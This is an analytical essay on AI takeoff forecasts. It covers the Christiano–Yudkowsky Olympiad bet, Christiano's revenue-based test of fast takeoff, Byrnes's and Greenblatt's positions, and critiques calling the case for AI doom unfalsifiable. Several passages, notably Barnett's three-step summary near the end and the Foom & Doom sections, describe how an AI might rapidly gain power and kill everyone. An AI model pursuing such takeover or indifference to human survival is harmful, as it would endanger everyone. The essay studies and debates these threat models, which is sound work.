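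Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the final positions. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16 per cent, that an AI would win gold at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these contests, and Yudkowsky gave no figure for this. The hardest problem was normally problem 6, but it was problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics.

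Before the 2025 contest, Christiano added details about the bet on the page of a Manifold prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal system, but would get no partial credit. Its makers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or have it make a hundred full attempts and report the best. Christiano would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

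He also noted an ambiguity in the deadline, since Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before that summer's contest. He would have put the probability at about 10 per cent if an AI had until the end of the year to attempt the 2025 problems.

### The result

Google DeepMind came close in July 2024. Its systems solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold, though they took up to three days on some of them. They solved problem 6 but not problem 3, which was the hardest under Christiano's rule because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

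On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level. OpenAI said the model worked under the same rules as the students, without tools or the internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (announcement reproduced in Willison 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Google DeepMind announced a gold-level result two days later. Each company's model solved the first five problems and scored 35 of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. Neither solved problem 6, which in 2025 was also the hardest under Christiano's rule.

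Christiano confirmed that the condition had been met, according to a comment on his post, and the market resolved to yes. Yudkowsky had won.

For the two forecasts, the Bayes factor is

0.16 / 0.08 = 2

On this evidence alone, an observer who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky's forecasting twice the weight of Christiano's. If no AI had won gold, the observer should have favoured Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano had calculated in advance that Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and that he himself would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did.

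Even a factor of 2 may be too much. One commenter thought about 1.05 was reasonable, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed, writing that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really wanted to compare the two men's models of AI.

### From 30 per cent to 50, with a condition

Christiano had also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent. In odds, that is a rise from 3/7 to 1, so the implied Bayes factor is 7/3, or about 2.3.

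That number compares two theories, whereas the factor of 2 compares two people. If he gave gold an 8 per cent chance overall, and a gold would raise his probability of hard takeoff from 30 per cent to 50, then he implicitly gave gold about a 13 per cent chance if takeoff would be hard and about 6 per cent if not. By the same figures, four contests without a gold should have lowered his probability of hard takeoff to about 28 per cent.

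People who quote the move to 50 per cent tend to leave out a condition. Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold in only some of the years, "without being able to solve the hardest problems", his update would be "somewhat more limited but in the same direction". This is what happened, since the gold came in one year out of four and neither model solved the hardest problem. He did not say how much smaller the update would be. If the result multiplied his odds by 1.5, he should have gone from 30 per cent to about 39.

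He thought gold would warrant some update because it would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social facts than on the "slow march of smooth ML scaling". If a laboratory can suddenly master a neglected subject by deciding to try, something similar might happen with AGI. OpenAI's win weakens this reasoning somewhat, because its researcher Alexander Wei said that the model had not reached this level through a "narrow, task-specific methodology". A general model that becomes good at mathematics along with other things looks more like the steady improvement of language models than like a special push on theorem proving.

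### Pace or takeoff speed?

The gold-medal result in 2025 was evidence about the pace of AI progress. Christiano had said that a gold might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 per cent to 40 per cent, which would double the odds. Shortly before the contest, he wrote on the market's page that public AI progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

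The pace of AI progress is different from takeoff speed, since AI could reach gold early and still transform the economy over many years, or reach it late and take off in a week. After the result, one commenter recalled that people had conflated slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both. The commenter had also "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

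Christiano had warned of this when he announced the bet. He said it would reveal little about deep facts about intelligence, whether trends continue, whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, or whether AI attracts heavy investment before it takes off. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had almost no trend to extrapolate. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about some of those questions but could not find a bet on any of them. They had also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could make a surprising prediction, but found none that would be settled in time.

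Other forecasts also count against reading the result as a victory for fast takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that gold was unlikely. One commenter on Christiano's post gave it 30 per cent on a hunch, and another sided with Yudkowsky for what he thought were different reasons. Soon after the market opened, a trader reported betting it down from 58 per cent to 40. Someone who had stayed at 40 per cent would have given gold 2.5 times the probability that Yudkowsky did and 5 times the probability that Christiano did, without needing a theory of takeoff.

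Yudkowsky gained from the result in the way permissive theories do. He had spread his probability more widely than Christiano, whose confident forecast failed. Christiano had said beforehand that an AI gold medal would support Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. But the result mostly supports caution about forecasting, which an advocate of slow takeoff can share.

How AI progressed to gold would have been a better test of smoothness than the date it got there. In early 2022 OpenAI had a theorem prover that could solve two problems adapted from past Olympiads. AI reached silver-medal level in 2024 and gold in 2025. This progress was fast, but it passed through the human range in steps, much as Christiano expected AI to do in many fields. In the discussion that led to the bet, he had suggested a side bet on this question. He gave only a 20 per cent chance that an AI that won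 gold would solve all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would think a leap past human level more likely. Both gold-winning models solved five, but Yudkowsky had never given a probability, so we can't tell how strongly this result counts against his view.

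## Christiano's revenue test and Byrnes's reply that his theory is not about language models

The Olympiad bet turned out to be mostly about the pace of AI progress, and the output-doubling test can't settle anything until AI affects the whole world economy. In 2023 Christiano proposed measuring the money AI earns before takeoff, which would start to change much earlier. He ended a calculation about this revenue by complaining that fast takeoff permits anything. Byrnes replied that the calculation had nothing to do with his own theory.

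### Six tenfold steps

On the slow view, as Christiano described it, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view they will earn less, but nobody had told him how much less, so he supplied a range himself. It ran from $10 million a year, roughly what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion, a little below the slow view's figure. He spread the probability *log-uniformly*, which means that each tenfold step is equally probable. The range has six such steps, so if takeoff is fast, it has a one in six chance of starting while revenue is between $10 million and $100 million, and the same chance at each later step.

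Christiano guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. Revenue had then climbed two of the six steps without a takeoff. The fast view gave that a probability of 2/3, while the slow view, which expects no takeoff anywhere in the range, gave it a probability of 1. The Bayes factor was therefore 3/2 in favour of slow takeoff. In general, if the fast view's range runs from L to H and revenue has reached R without a takeoff,

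Bayes factor for slow takeoff = log(H/L) / log(H/R)

At $100 billion the factor is 6/2, or 3. At $1 trillion it is 6, and at $10 trillion the probability of the fast view falls to zero. Each tenfold increase in revenue counts more against fast takeoff than the one before. Going from $10 million to $100 million multiplies the odds against it by 1.2, while going from $100 billion to $1 trillion doubles them.

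Christiano expected the objection that no evidence of this kind could ever support fast takeoff. He accepted this as just how things are, and gave the example of two people, Alice and Bob. Alice thinks the world will end at time 1, while Bob thinks it will end at some random time between 0 and 1. Bob hasn't reasoned badly, but he loses ground as long as the world carries on, because he said it might have ended by then. The odds have moved against him, relative to Alice, by a factor of 2 at time 0.5 and by a factor of 10 at time 0.9.

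Bob would win outright if the world ended early, because that would refute Alice. An early takeoff would likewise settle the revenue test. Suppose someone thought fast takeoff was 50 per cent likely when AI earned $10 million. She should have put the chance of a takeoff before $1 billion at one in six. That takeoff would have made her certain that takeoff was fast, while reaching $1 billion without one would lower her confidence to 40 per cent. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average 50 per cent, so the test isn't biased against fast takeoff. But only the takeoff itself can raise her confidence, and few people will be checking forecasts by then.

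### The run rates of 2026

Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. It went far beyond that. AI companies usually report a *run rate*, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rather than the revenue they booked over a year. Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, put OpenAI's above $40 billion. Six weeks later, Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported nearly $70 billion for OpenAI. The Anthropic figure and the higher OpenAI figure both come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the latter.

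The two companies' run rates total between $105 billion and $135 billion, which makes the factor 3.0 to 3.2. The uncertainty has a limited effect because the calculation depends on tenfold steps. Doubling the higher total, to allow for Google and other companies, would raise the factor only to 3.8. A company whose revenue triples every year has booked about 60 per cent of its run rate over the past twelve months, so using booked revenue would lower the factor to between 2.7 and 2.9.

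The table shows what the calculation does to people who start with different levels of confidence in fast takeoff.

| Confidence before any revenue | At $1 billion | At $100 billion | At $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| 90% | 86% | 75% | 60% |
| 99% | 98.5% | 97% | 94% |

These figures start from $10 million. Anyone who had already allowed for the first $1 billion in 2023 should only halve her odds for the rise since then, which would take her from 50 per cent to 33 per cent.

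Christiano had doubts about revenue as a measure because it depends on accounting, for example on whether one firm sells AI to another or uses it internally. He thought the cost of the systems might be more reliable. He was also unsure that "general and giant deep learning systems" was the right category, though he thought it was probably right for judging people who actually believe in slow takeoff. Byrnes objected to that choice of category.

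### How much the range matters

The answer depends on a range that Christiano chose on other people's behalf. He accepted that by his usual test the matter is not technically settled until AI revenue reaches about $100 trillion a year, and he was willing to use that figure as the ceiling. The table shows how the answer for revenue of $100 billion changes under this and some other assumptions.

| Where fast takeoff puts its probability | Factor | From 50% | From 90% | From 99% |
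|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $1 trillion | 5 | 17% | 64% | 95% |
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3 | 25% | 75% | 97% |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.3 | 30% | 79% | 98% |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2 | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| $10 million to $10 trillion, each dollar equally likely | 1.01 | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% |

Moving the ceiling changes the result only modestly, far less than dropping the assumption that each tenfold step in revenue is equally likely. If every dollar amount up to $10 trillion were equally likely instead, $100 billion would be only 1 per cent of the way to the ceiling, and revenue so far would be almost no evidence. Nobody in the exchange proposed that, and it would be an odd belief, since it implies a 90 per cent chance that AI earns more than $1 trillion before a fast takeoff.

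Christiano pressed Byrnes about the last row. A believer who puts all her probability between $1 trillion and $10 trillion has lost none of it yet, but she would lose half by the time revenue reached about $3 trillion and the rest by $10 trillion. Christiano asked what principle makes $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

### Tritium and plate tectonics

Byrnes said that his own view was "probably fast takeoff", by which he meant that AI would leave humanity far behind less than two years after people widely understood how AGI algorithms could work. He did not think that language models were an early form of AGI, or that any early form existed yet. He therefore thought it was invalid for Christiano to ask for a prediction about the earnings of some other kind of software, notice that fast takeoff did not constrain the answer, and then treat a log-uniform spread as the theory's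 forecast.

Byrnes compared the theory to the law of conservation of energy, which implies nothing about the half-life of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. It would be wrong to read the law as predicting that the half-life is equally likely to fall anywhere between a femtosecond and the age of the universe. A physicist who believes in the law will estimate the half-life from other things she knows about nuclei, and nobody thinks less of the law because of that. Fast-takeoff theory and plate tectonics both leave AI revenue open, and Byrnes thought no less of either for it. To forecast revenue, he would ask what current systems can do, what they might do later and how large the markets are.

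In the terms used earlier, Byrnes was claiming that his theory is silent rather than permissive. This is a good objection to the log-uniform range, which was Christiano's guess at what believers ought to think. The factor of 3 depends on that range, so it doesn't apply to someone who never held it.

But the analogy fails because whether a takeoff is fast, in the usual sense, depends on what AI earned beforehand, whereas conservation of energy doesn't depend on the half-life of tritium. Christiano said at once that if software that isn't AGI transforms the world before AGI arrives, "that would just be a slow takeoff", and AGI in Byrnes's sense would matter much less for reducing the risks of AI. Byrnes could hold any view of AGI he liked without making predictions about revenue, but by calling the takeoff fast, he was also predicting that earlier AI would not transform the world.

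Part of this disagreement is over definitions. Byrnes's two years start when people understand how to build AGI, and that definition allows language models to transform the economy first. Taken literally, his theory really does imply nothing about their revenue. But it could then come true in a world that Christiano would call a slow takeoff, so it no longer contradicts him.

Byrnes answered "Fair enough!" and said he did expect that AI would not transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions did unless it was importantly different from today's language models. This sets an upper limit on the expected impact of AI similar to today's language models, though he gave no figure for it.

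### Where the improbability has to sit

Once Byrnes had accepted a ceiling, he and Christiano argued about where it was. Byrnes suggested that language models might become about as important as the internet, the car or the printing press, and then stop gaining. That would be enormous by ordinary standards but wouldn't change the problem of AGI much. Christiano said the view was fine, but he wanted Byrnes's probabilities for where the gains would stop. If Byrnes had thought they might stop at $5 billion in revenue, then revenue passing that level should count against his view. If he had been certain all along that they would stop between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, he needed a reason for that certainty.

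Byrnes partly answered this. He argued that nobody sensible could have expected annual revenue from AI short of AGI to stay below $1 billion forever, since translation is supposedly a $60 billion industry and tourists were already using a bad translation program in the 1990s. The slow view's prediction that AI would earn over $1 billion was therefore obvious, and only its controversial prediction, that AI would earn over $100 trillion, could separate the two theories. He admitted that he was guessing about what people in the past had found obvious, and that he had not made the prediction in advance.

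Christiano thought people could reasonably have doubted that training a system to imitate text would produce something able to handle customer support, write marketing copy or help programmers. Byrnes agreed that anyone surprised by what language models could do should update their views. But once he had done so himself, he did not see what more he would learn from the revenue figure. He considered $1 billion small for an information-technology industry worth over a trillion, and was mostly surprised that the figure was so low.

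If two people already agree about what a system can do, they may learn about marketing, prices and competition from its sales, but little more about takeoff. Christiano replied that $1 billion in revenue was a reasonable indicator of how general the systems were and how much they could automate. If they became more useful every year, he would grow more sceptical of a fundamental divide between them and AGI.

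The part of the slow view's prediction that was obvious has also shrunk since then. The 2026 run rates are about twice Byrnes's figure for the whole translation industry and around a tenth of his trillion-dollar minimum for information technology. The old translation programs are no longer enough to show that everyone should have expected revenue this large. Some people may still have expected it, and Byrnes never said that $100 billion would surprise him.

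Christiano allowed one realistic way to believe in fast takeoff without predicting anything about existing systems, which is to think that AGI is coming so soon that other AI won't have time to grow large first. Another participant read Yudkowsky this way. On this reading, weak AI can be useful, and its revenue keeps growing at its existing rate until AGI arrives, possibly when AI is already a ten-trillion-dollar industry but probably sooner.

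Someone who believes this should update mainly on the years that pass without a takeoff, rather than on revenue growth. Suppose that in 2023 she gave AGI and a fast takeoff a 10 per cent chance each year. The probability of three years without one is 0.9³, or 73 per cent, so she should shift her odds against her theory by a factor of about 1.4. The growth in revenue from $1 billion to over $100 billion adds little, because her theory never required revenue to stay low. Christiano's calculation gives a factor of 2 for the same three years. Which factor is right depends on why she expected takeoff to come before AI had transformed the economy, and advocates of fast takeoff have often left that unclear.

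### Two bits of evidence

Another reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that his theory doesn't cover revenue. The theory is that there are two kinds of cognitive work, and only one leads to general intelligence. The weaker kind might still earn a great deal. In this reader's view, Yudkowsky should become less sure how much money weak cognition can make, and the reader thought he had. But revenue would not weaken his belief in the divide unless the systems' output showed properties that he had said weak cognition could not have.

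Christiano replied that people who believe in such a divide had generally been surprised by language models, and that he had seen only vague accounts of where the divide lay. He asked for a description of the tasks that language models can't do. Without one, he said, he would judge the view by his own understanding of what it implied.

The same reader also asked why Christiano put so much weight on such weak evidence. Christiano had estimated that the progress and investment of recent years were almost certain if large deep-learning systems were going to transform the world, and perhaps 25 per cent likely otherwise. That is a likelihood ratio of 4, or two bits of evidence, where each bit is a factor of 2. It supports the importance of deep learning, which a believer in fast takeoff could accept, and does not directly support slow takeoff. Someone very confident of fast takeoff could reply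 that he had updated by two bits and still thought it the most likely hypothesis, which to an outsider would look exactly like ignoring the evidence.

The arithmetic supports the reader. Two bits of evidence against fast takeoff lower a person's confidence from 90 per cent to 69, but from 99 per cent only to 96, and from 99.9 per cent only to 99.6. If Yudkowsky started out that confident, his continued belief in fast takeoff doesn't show that he failed to update. One can still complain that his prior was too high, and the reader had some sympathy with that.

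Christiano answered that a factor of 2 is about as much evidence as people normally get between realistic views in a messy subject. Ten such factors take a person from 99.9 per cent confidence to 50, so a believer can't ignore a couple of them every few years. He did not see at what point someone with Yudkowsky's view would ever become less confident in it. He also remarked that Yudkowsky had scorned people who gave only a 50 per cent chance that the response to Covid would be as inept as it was, which is also an error of a factor of 2.

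This demand is fair as long as the evidence is new each time. It is new in the revenue calculation, because each factor applies to what remains after the previous one. The factor of 3/2 for the first $1 billion and the factor of 2 for the rise to $100 billion therefore multiply to 3 without counting any evidence twice.

Christiano wanted proponents of fast takeoff to go on record more than he wanted them to change their minds. He said he had no complaint about people who still found fast takeoff more plausible. He objected that they stated the view in a way that made it impossible to test against events, and that they did not acknowledge the evidence that had come in.

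### What Byrnes expects instead

Two years later, Byrnes partly supplied a record. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never lead to superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of AI, whose learning algorithm resembles the human brain's. Nobody yet knows how such an algorithm works, but his evidence that one exists is the brain itself. The brain's design has to fit into a rather small genome, and the same design, unmodified, took people from living on the African savannah to inventing farming, computers and rockets.

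Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train AI of this kind to human level, with a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using for language models in 2022. He expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 person-years of further research once the new approach does anything that seems impressive and on the way to AGI. That research would take at most about two years, and could take almost no time if a single training run went from irrelevant to superhuman.

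Byrnes's theory, unlike Yudkowsky's, does not require recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop whose strength Yudkowsky could not measure. Byrnes thinks that an AI good enough at AI research to improve itself quickly would already be past the disputed stage, since the same competence would extend to everything else. His theory does require the last stretch of ordinary research to be very short.

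Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world not wildly different from today's, with better chips and with cheaper, more widespread language models that people take for granted. He says he expects nothing like Christiano's four-year doubling of world output beforehand. So by 2025 his theory had come to rule out some outcomes in the years before takeoff, though the economic gains it ruled out were still far above anything AI has earned. He wrote that the new kind of AI was "probably" 5 to 25 years away. The sequel, *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that without a conceptual breakthrough such an AI would pursue its goals with no concern for whether people live or die.

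### What language models are supposed never to do

Christiano had asked for a task, and Byrnes names one in *Foom & Doom 1*. He writes that existing AIs are nowhere near being able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human intervention, and he expects language models never will be. People do such things without any outside intelligence assigning them tasks. He adds that we should find out "quite soon" whether language models can reach superintelligence.

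This is a much better commitment than anything Yudkowsky offered in 2008, because it could fail before any takeoff. It also explains why total revenue doesn't change Byrnes's mind. His claim is compatible with language models bringing in over $100 billion a year under human direction, but a single company earning $1 billion would contradict it if a language model had founded and run the company alone. The table shows what his 2025 position allows and what it rules out.

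| Observation | Bearing on Byrnes's position |
|---|---|
| A language model founds a company and takes it to $1 billion a year unaided | Contradicts his claim about language models |
| World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Contradicts his forecast for the economy |
| A new kind of AI becomes clearly impressive, then needs five more years to become superintelligent | Contradicts his forecast of at most about two years |
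| Language models earn $1 trillion a year with people in charge | Allowed |
| No new kind of AI by 2050 | Outside his likely range, but he says it could take longer |

Even the company test bears on takeoff only indirectly. If a language model passed it, Byrnes would lose his main reason for disagreeing with most AI safety researchers, who in his account think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He could still hold that the more powerful kind of AI was coming and would arrive suddenly. Similarly, he is not sure he would care if language models discovered the new approach by themselves, because he wants to talk about the world after the discovery. And if he is wrong about AI racing past human level, and the world gets five years of mediocre AGI first, he thinks superintelligence will still arrive later and be able to overpower everything else. Yudkowsky made a similar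 argument in 2021 when he said that rapid growth would not save anyone.

Byrnes has also slightly revised his view of what language models can't do. In the podcast *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Liron (2026) said that AI agents were now handling programming tasks that used to take him a whole weekend, and asked Byrnes whether they had got further than he expected. Byrnes said he had never had a strong view, but supposed that if forced to guess, he would have been surprised. He also withdrew the word "plateau", saying that language models might keep improving, as chess programs do at chess, while remaining permanently weaker than people in certain respects. He thought they struggled more the further they went from their training data.

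Liron objected that novelty was no longer much of a barrier, because after each success one can decide that the task wasn't novel. Christiano had predicted this in 2023, when he told Byrnes that someone shameless enough could go on saying "it's not real strong cognition" until the end. Byrnes answered in the interview that the internet has so much code that almost any programming task resembles some of it. That may well be true, but it doesn't help an observer tell in advance which tasks will count as novel.

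In the comments on his 2026 post *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes repeated that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". But he found it tricky to turn this into concrete predictions. He was confident that language models could not wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries beyond our own and colonise the galaxy.

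Byrnes gave a more usable criterion in the same discussion. One reader argued that mathematical discoveries mostly rearrange familiar ideas around a small new one. Byrnes replied that this holds only for small enough steps, such as the recent mathematical results from language models, which mathematicians with the right background could quickly understand using ideas they already had. He contrasted this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that, in training runs of up to 72 hours, surpassed everything people had learned about chess and Go over centuries. A language model would be doing the sort of thing he says they don't do if it built up a large body of new, interconnected mathematical ideas that experts had to study for years. This criterion is vague about borderline cases, and he did not offer it as a bet, but it concerns the output itself, which Yudkowsky's defender had said would be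 relevant.

### Greenblatt's objection, and his 3 per cent

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He doubted that the new kind of AI would stay unimpressive until the last moment. He argued that someone will have a worse version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one, and that people may combine it with language models. He expected somebody to automate large parts of AI research by running a less efficient version on a much bigger cluster, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He added that modern language models also have a simple core, which he thought one could explain in 30 pages, and that they still took years of work.

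Byrnes accepted that worse versions would come first, but he claimed they would not look impressive. To impress people, they would have to do things that language models can't, and by the time they could, little would remain to be done. Another participant argued that evolution proceeds by small improvements, so the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that are useful separately. A further reply compared reproducing the algorithm to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but a copy may do nothing until the last piece is in place.

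The steam engine shows that Byrnes could be right, but also how little warning he expects. Nobody would see the new AI's usefulness rising as the threshold approached, and he doesn't propose anything else to measure. Fermi's pile was also useless for power, but it had a neutron count to watch. Byrnes does think that understanding of the brain would come first, so progress in neuroscience might be worth tracking, though he doesn't say how much would mean that the threshold was near.

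One of Byrnes's own comparisons weakens his case. He likened language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new kind of AI to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt noted that the older Go programs were already quite strong. If the comparison holds, language models should automate a substantial share of human work before the new AI overtakes them. That would be very different from a superintelligence appearing in a basement.

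In a separate comment, Greenblatt put the probability of the extreme scenario at about 3 per cent. In that scenario, a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. His estimate is conditional on no larger group having built powerful AI first and on other groups not deliberately holding back. He did not consider the estimate stable, and said his forecast would be slightly higher out of deference to people who find the scenario more likely.

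Greenblatt also thought that events had counted against Byrnes's perspective without falsifying it. That perspective made almost no prediction about investment or the economic effects of earlier AI, though Yudkowsky at least had expected no such effects. Slower views predicted massive investment, which then happened. Greenblatt called this an update of roughly 2:1 and said it would make little difference to someone who was very confident.

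The 2:1 ratio is close to what the revenue calculation gives, but it explains very little of why Greenblatt's estimate is as low as 3 per cent. Reversing an update of that size would raise his estimate only to about 6 per cent. The rest of his doubt comes from his arguments about cruder versions and computing power, which he could have made before language models earned any revenue.

Christiano's probability for fast takeoff, as most people use the term, is higher than 3 per cent. The takeoff he considered slower would last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade, so much of that range falls within the two years that usually count as fast. He also gave a 10 per cent chance to a sudden jump worth at least two years of progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and thought people in AI safety somewhat underrated this possibility.

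### Whose prediction does the revenue fit?

In 2026 the question came up again in an online discussion. One participant thought AI's economic effects were surprisingly small given how capable and easy to use the best models had become, and took this as evidence for Yudkowsky's model of the world over Christiano's. Another answered that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4 per cent of American GDP, or roughly $120 billion, and tripling every year. He thought Yudkowsky's model implied much less revenue than this, while Christiano would have guessed a bit too high for AI of this ability, but not wildly so.

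They were comparing the same number with different expectations. $120 billion is enormous compared with what someone who expected AI to come from ten people in a basement would have predicted, but it may be rather small compared with what someone in 2021 might have expected from AI that could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and was also good for general work. The first participant argued that anyone in 2021 who heard that such models were widely available would also have expected to know by now whether world output was going to double over four years first. Nobody knows yet, which he found surprising on most of the models people held in 2021. His point is some evidence against the slow view, which predicts that revenue will keep pace with ability. It would be better evidence if someone had written down in 2021 how much revenue they expected from an AI of that ability.

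The other participant thought Christiano had expected AI to earn over $10 trillion a year before any AI could easily take over the world. He conceded in turn that this now seemed unlikely, though still plausible, but he thought $1 trillion was likely. On a logarithmic scale, that outcome would be closer to Christiano's view than to Yudkowsky's, although the participant was partly judging his own forecast. If revenue tripled every year, $120 billion would become $1 trillion in about two years and $10 trillion in about four. For the slow view to be right, takeoff must not happen before then.

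Faster revenue growth would not necessarily support Christiano's view. The same participant thought that AI revenue might soon grow tenfold a year if Anthropic, the faster-growing company, came to dominate the total. Suppose, unrealistically, that every dollar of AI revenue adds a dollar to world output, and that the rest of the economy grows at 3 per cent a year. If AI revenue triples every year, output will have more than doubled in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is slow by Christiano's test. If AI revenue grows tenfold every year, output will have risen only about 26 per cent in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, so takeoff is fast. Under the 2023 calculation, each tenfold step on the way would still have counted as evidence for slow takeoff.

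## The charge of unfalsifiability against the case for AI doom, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, critics have also called the case for *doom* unfalsifiable. Doom is the field's term for AI far more capable than people killing everyone, which the case holds is probable. This claim is separate from fast takeoff. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that everyone would still die even if world output first doubled over four years. Critics often attack both claims at once, but an argument against one may not weaken the other.

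### Barnett asks for predictions

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the AI company Mechanize, replied online to MIRI's announcement of its communications strategy. He complained that MIRI's researchers rarely predict anything about the period before doom that their opponents don't also predict. He understood several of them to put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development. His own figure was below 20 per cent.

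Odds of 4 to 1 in favour and 4 to 1 against differ by a factor of 16, so the disagreement is large even at the boundaries of those ranges. Barnett thought that anyone whose model of the world justified such confidence should be able to use it to make a prediction that others could check first. As far as he knew, MIRI had in 20 years made no major prediction about AI that events had confirmed.

He summarised MIRI's case in three steps. First, someone builds an AGI that is a single agent with long-term values of its own. Second, it rapidly becomes powerful enough to take over the world, perhaps through recursive self-improvement. Third, its values have almost nothing to do with the ones its makers tried to give it, so it kills everyone. If doom required all three steps, each would need a probability of about 93 per cent, given the steps before it, for doom to be 80 per cent likely. Another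 participant objected that Soares regards his own case as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes to doom would be enough.

Only the middle step is about takeoff. Someone could accept Barnett's complaint about the AGI's values and still expect a fast takeoff, or expect doom after a slow one.

Barnett mainly objects that MIRI is too confident. His estimate that the probability of doom is below 20 per cent also relies on a low prior, which he based on the record of earlier technologies. But no earlier technology was more intelligent than the people who built it, and the record can't settle the two sides' disagreement about how much that matters.

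### Are endpoints easier to predict than paths?

Barnett knew Yudkowsky's main reply, that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the points on the way to it. He called this a cop-out, because the points on the way are usually easier to predict. Several participants answered him with examples.

One example was Stockfish 16, a chess program far stronger than any person. We can predict that it will beat a human player without being able to predict its moves. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99 per cent. The example supports Yudkowsky, since the result of the game is much easier to predict than the moves leading to it. But chess ratings are calculated from many finished games, and there is no comparable record of contests with a superintelligence.

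Barnett also thought the comparison left too much out. It assumes that all people are on one side of a contest and all AIs on the other, that only one side can win, and that the AI wants to win. It doesn't specify whether winning means killing everyone or just ending up with more resources.

Another example was a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Nobody can predict when it will decay, but the chance that it survives for an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. This supports Yudkowsky too, although the theory also gives the atom a 50 per cent chance of decaying in the first minute and a 97 per cent chance within five. A physicist with a thousand such atoms could check those figures long before the hour was up.

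Chemists can often calculate the stable state in which a reaction will end, while the unstable states in between are hard to observe. This is perhaps the best example for Yudkowsky, because the equilibrium doesn't depend on the route. Barnett accepted it, but pointed out that we have strong theoretical and empirical reasons to expect chemicals to settle into an equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that AGI leads to the same end however people develop it. Even in chemistry, the equilibrium may be a poor forecast. Graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but diamond turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to observe.

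A participant on the other side argued that knowing how something will end usually lets us predict some of what happens before then, though not everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, even if she can't say what colour it is. Similarly, people who predicted early on that Covid would infect millions within five months were also predicting roughly how many it would infect by the second month. If infections grow by the same factor each month, from 1,000 to a million in five months, there should be about 16,000 after two.

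Both sides appealed to climate forecasting. A defender of Yudkowsky noted that we can forecast the climate of 2100 but not the weather in two months. Yudkowsky's critics replied that a forecast for 2100 nearly always includes forecasts for 2040 and 2070, and depends on assumptions about emissions in every year until then. Barnett added that the example compares an average (climate) with a single outcome (weather), rather than a late date with an early one.

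The same defender then gave a better example, a projection that the Gulf Stream will collapse by 2095, with 2050 as the median date. On his reading, it will almost certainly be gone in 2100, but there is about a 60 per cent chance that it will still be there in 2040. The later state is therefore easier to predict, as happens whenever an event is almost certain but its timing is not. However, the projection still implies about a 40 per cent chance of collapse by 2040, so a Gulf Stream still flowing then would be some evidence against it.

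| Example | Whom it supports | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yudkowsky | The winner is predictable and the moves are not, but we know this from past games |
| Radioactive atom | Yudkowsky, in part | The decay is nearly certain by the end, but the theory also gives odds for every minute |
| Chemical equilibrium | Yudkowsky | The end doesn't depend on the route, according to a well-tested theory |
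| Gulf Stream | Yudkowsky, in part | The state in 2100 is easier to predict, but the projection covers 2040 too |
| Climate in 2100 | His critics | The forecast includes the decades in between |
| Asteroid | His critics | Its path implies where it will be before the impact |
| Epidemic | His critics | The same growth implies a number for each month |

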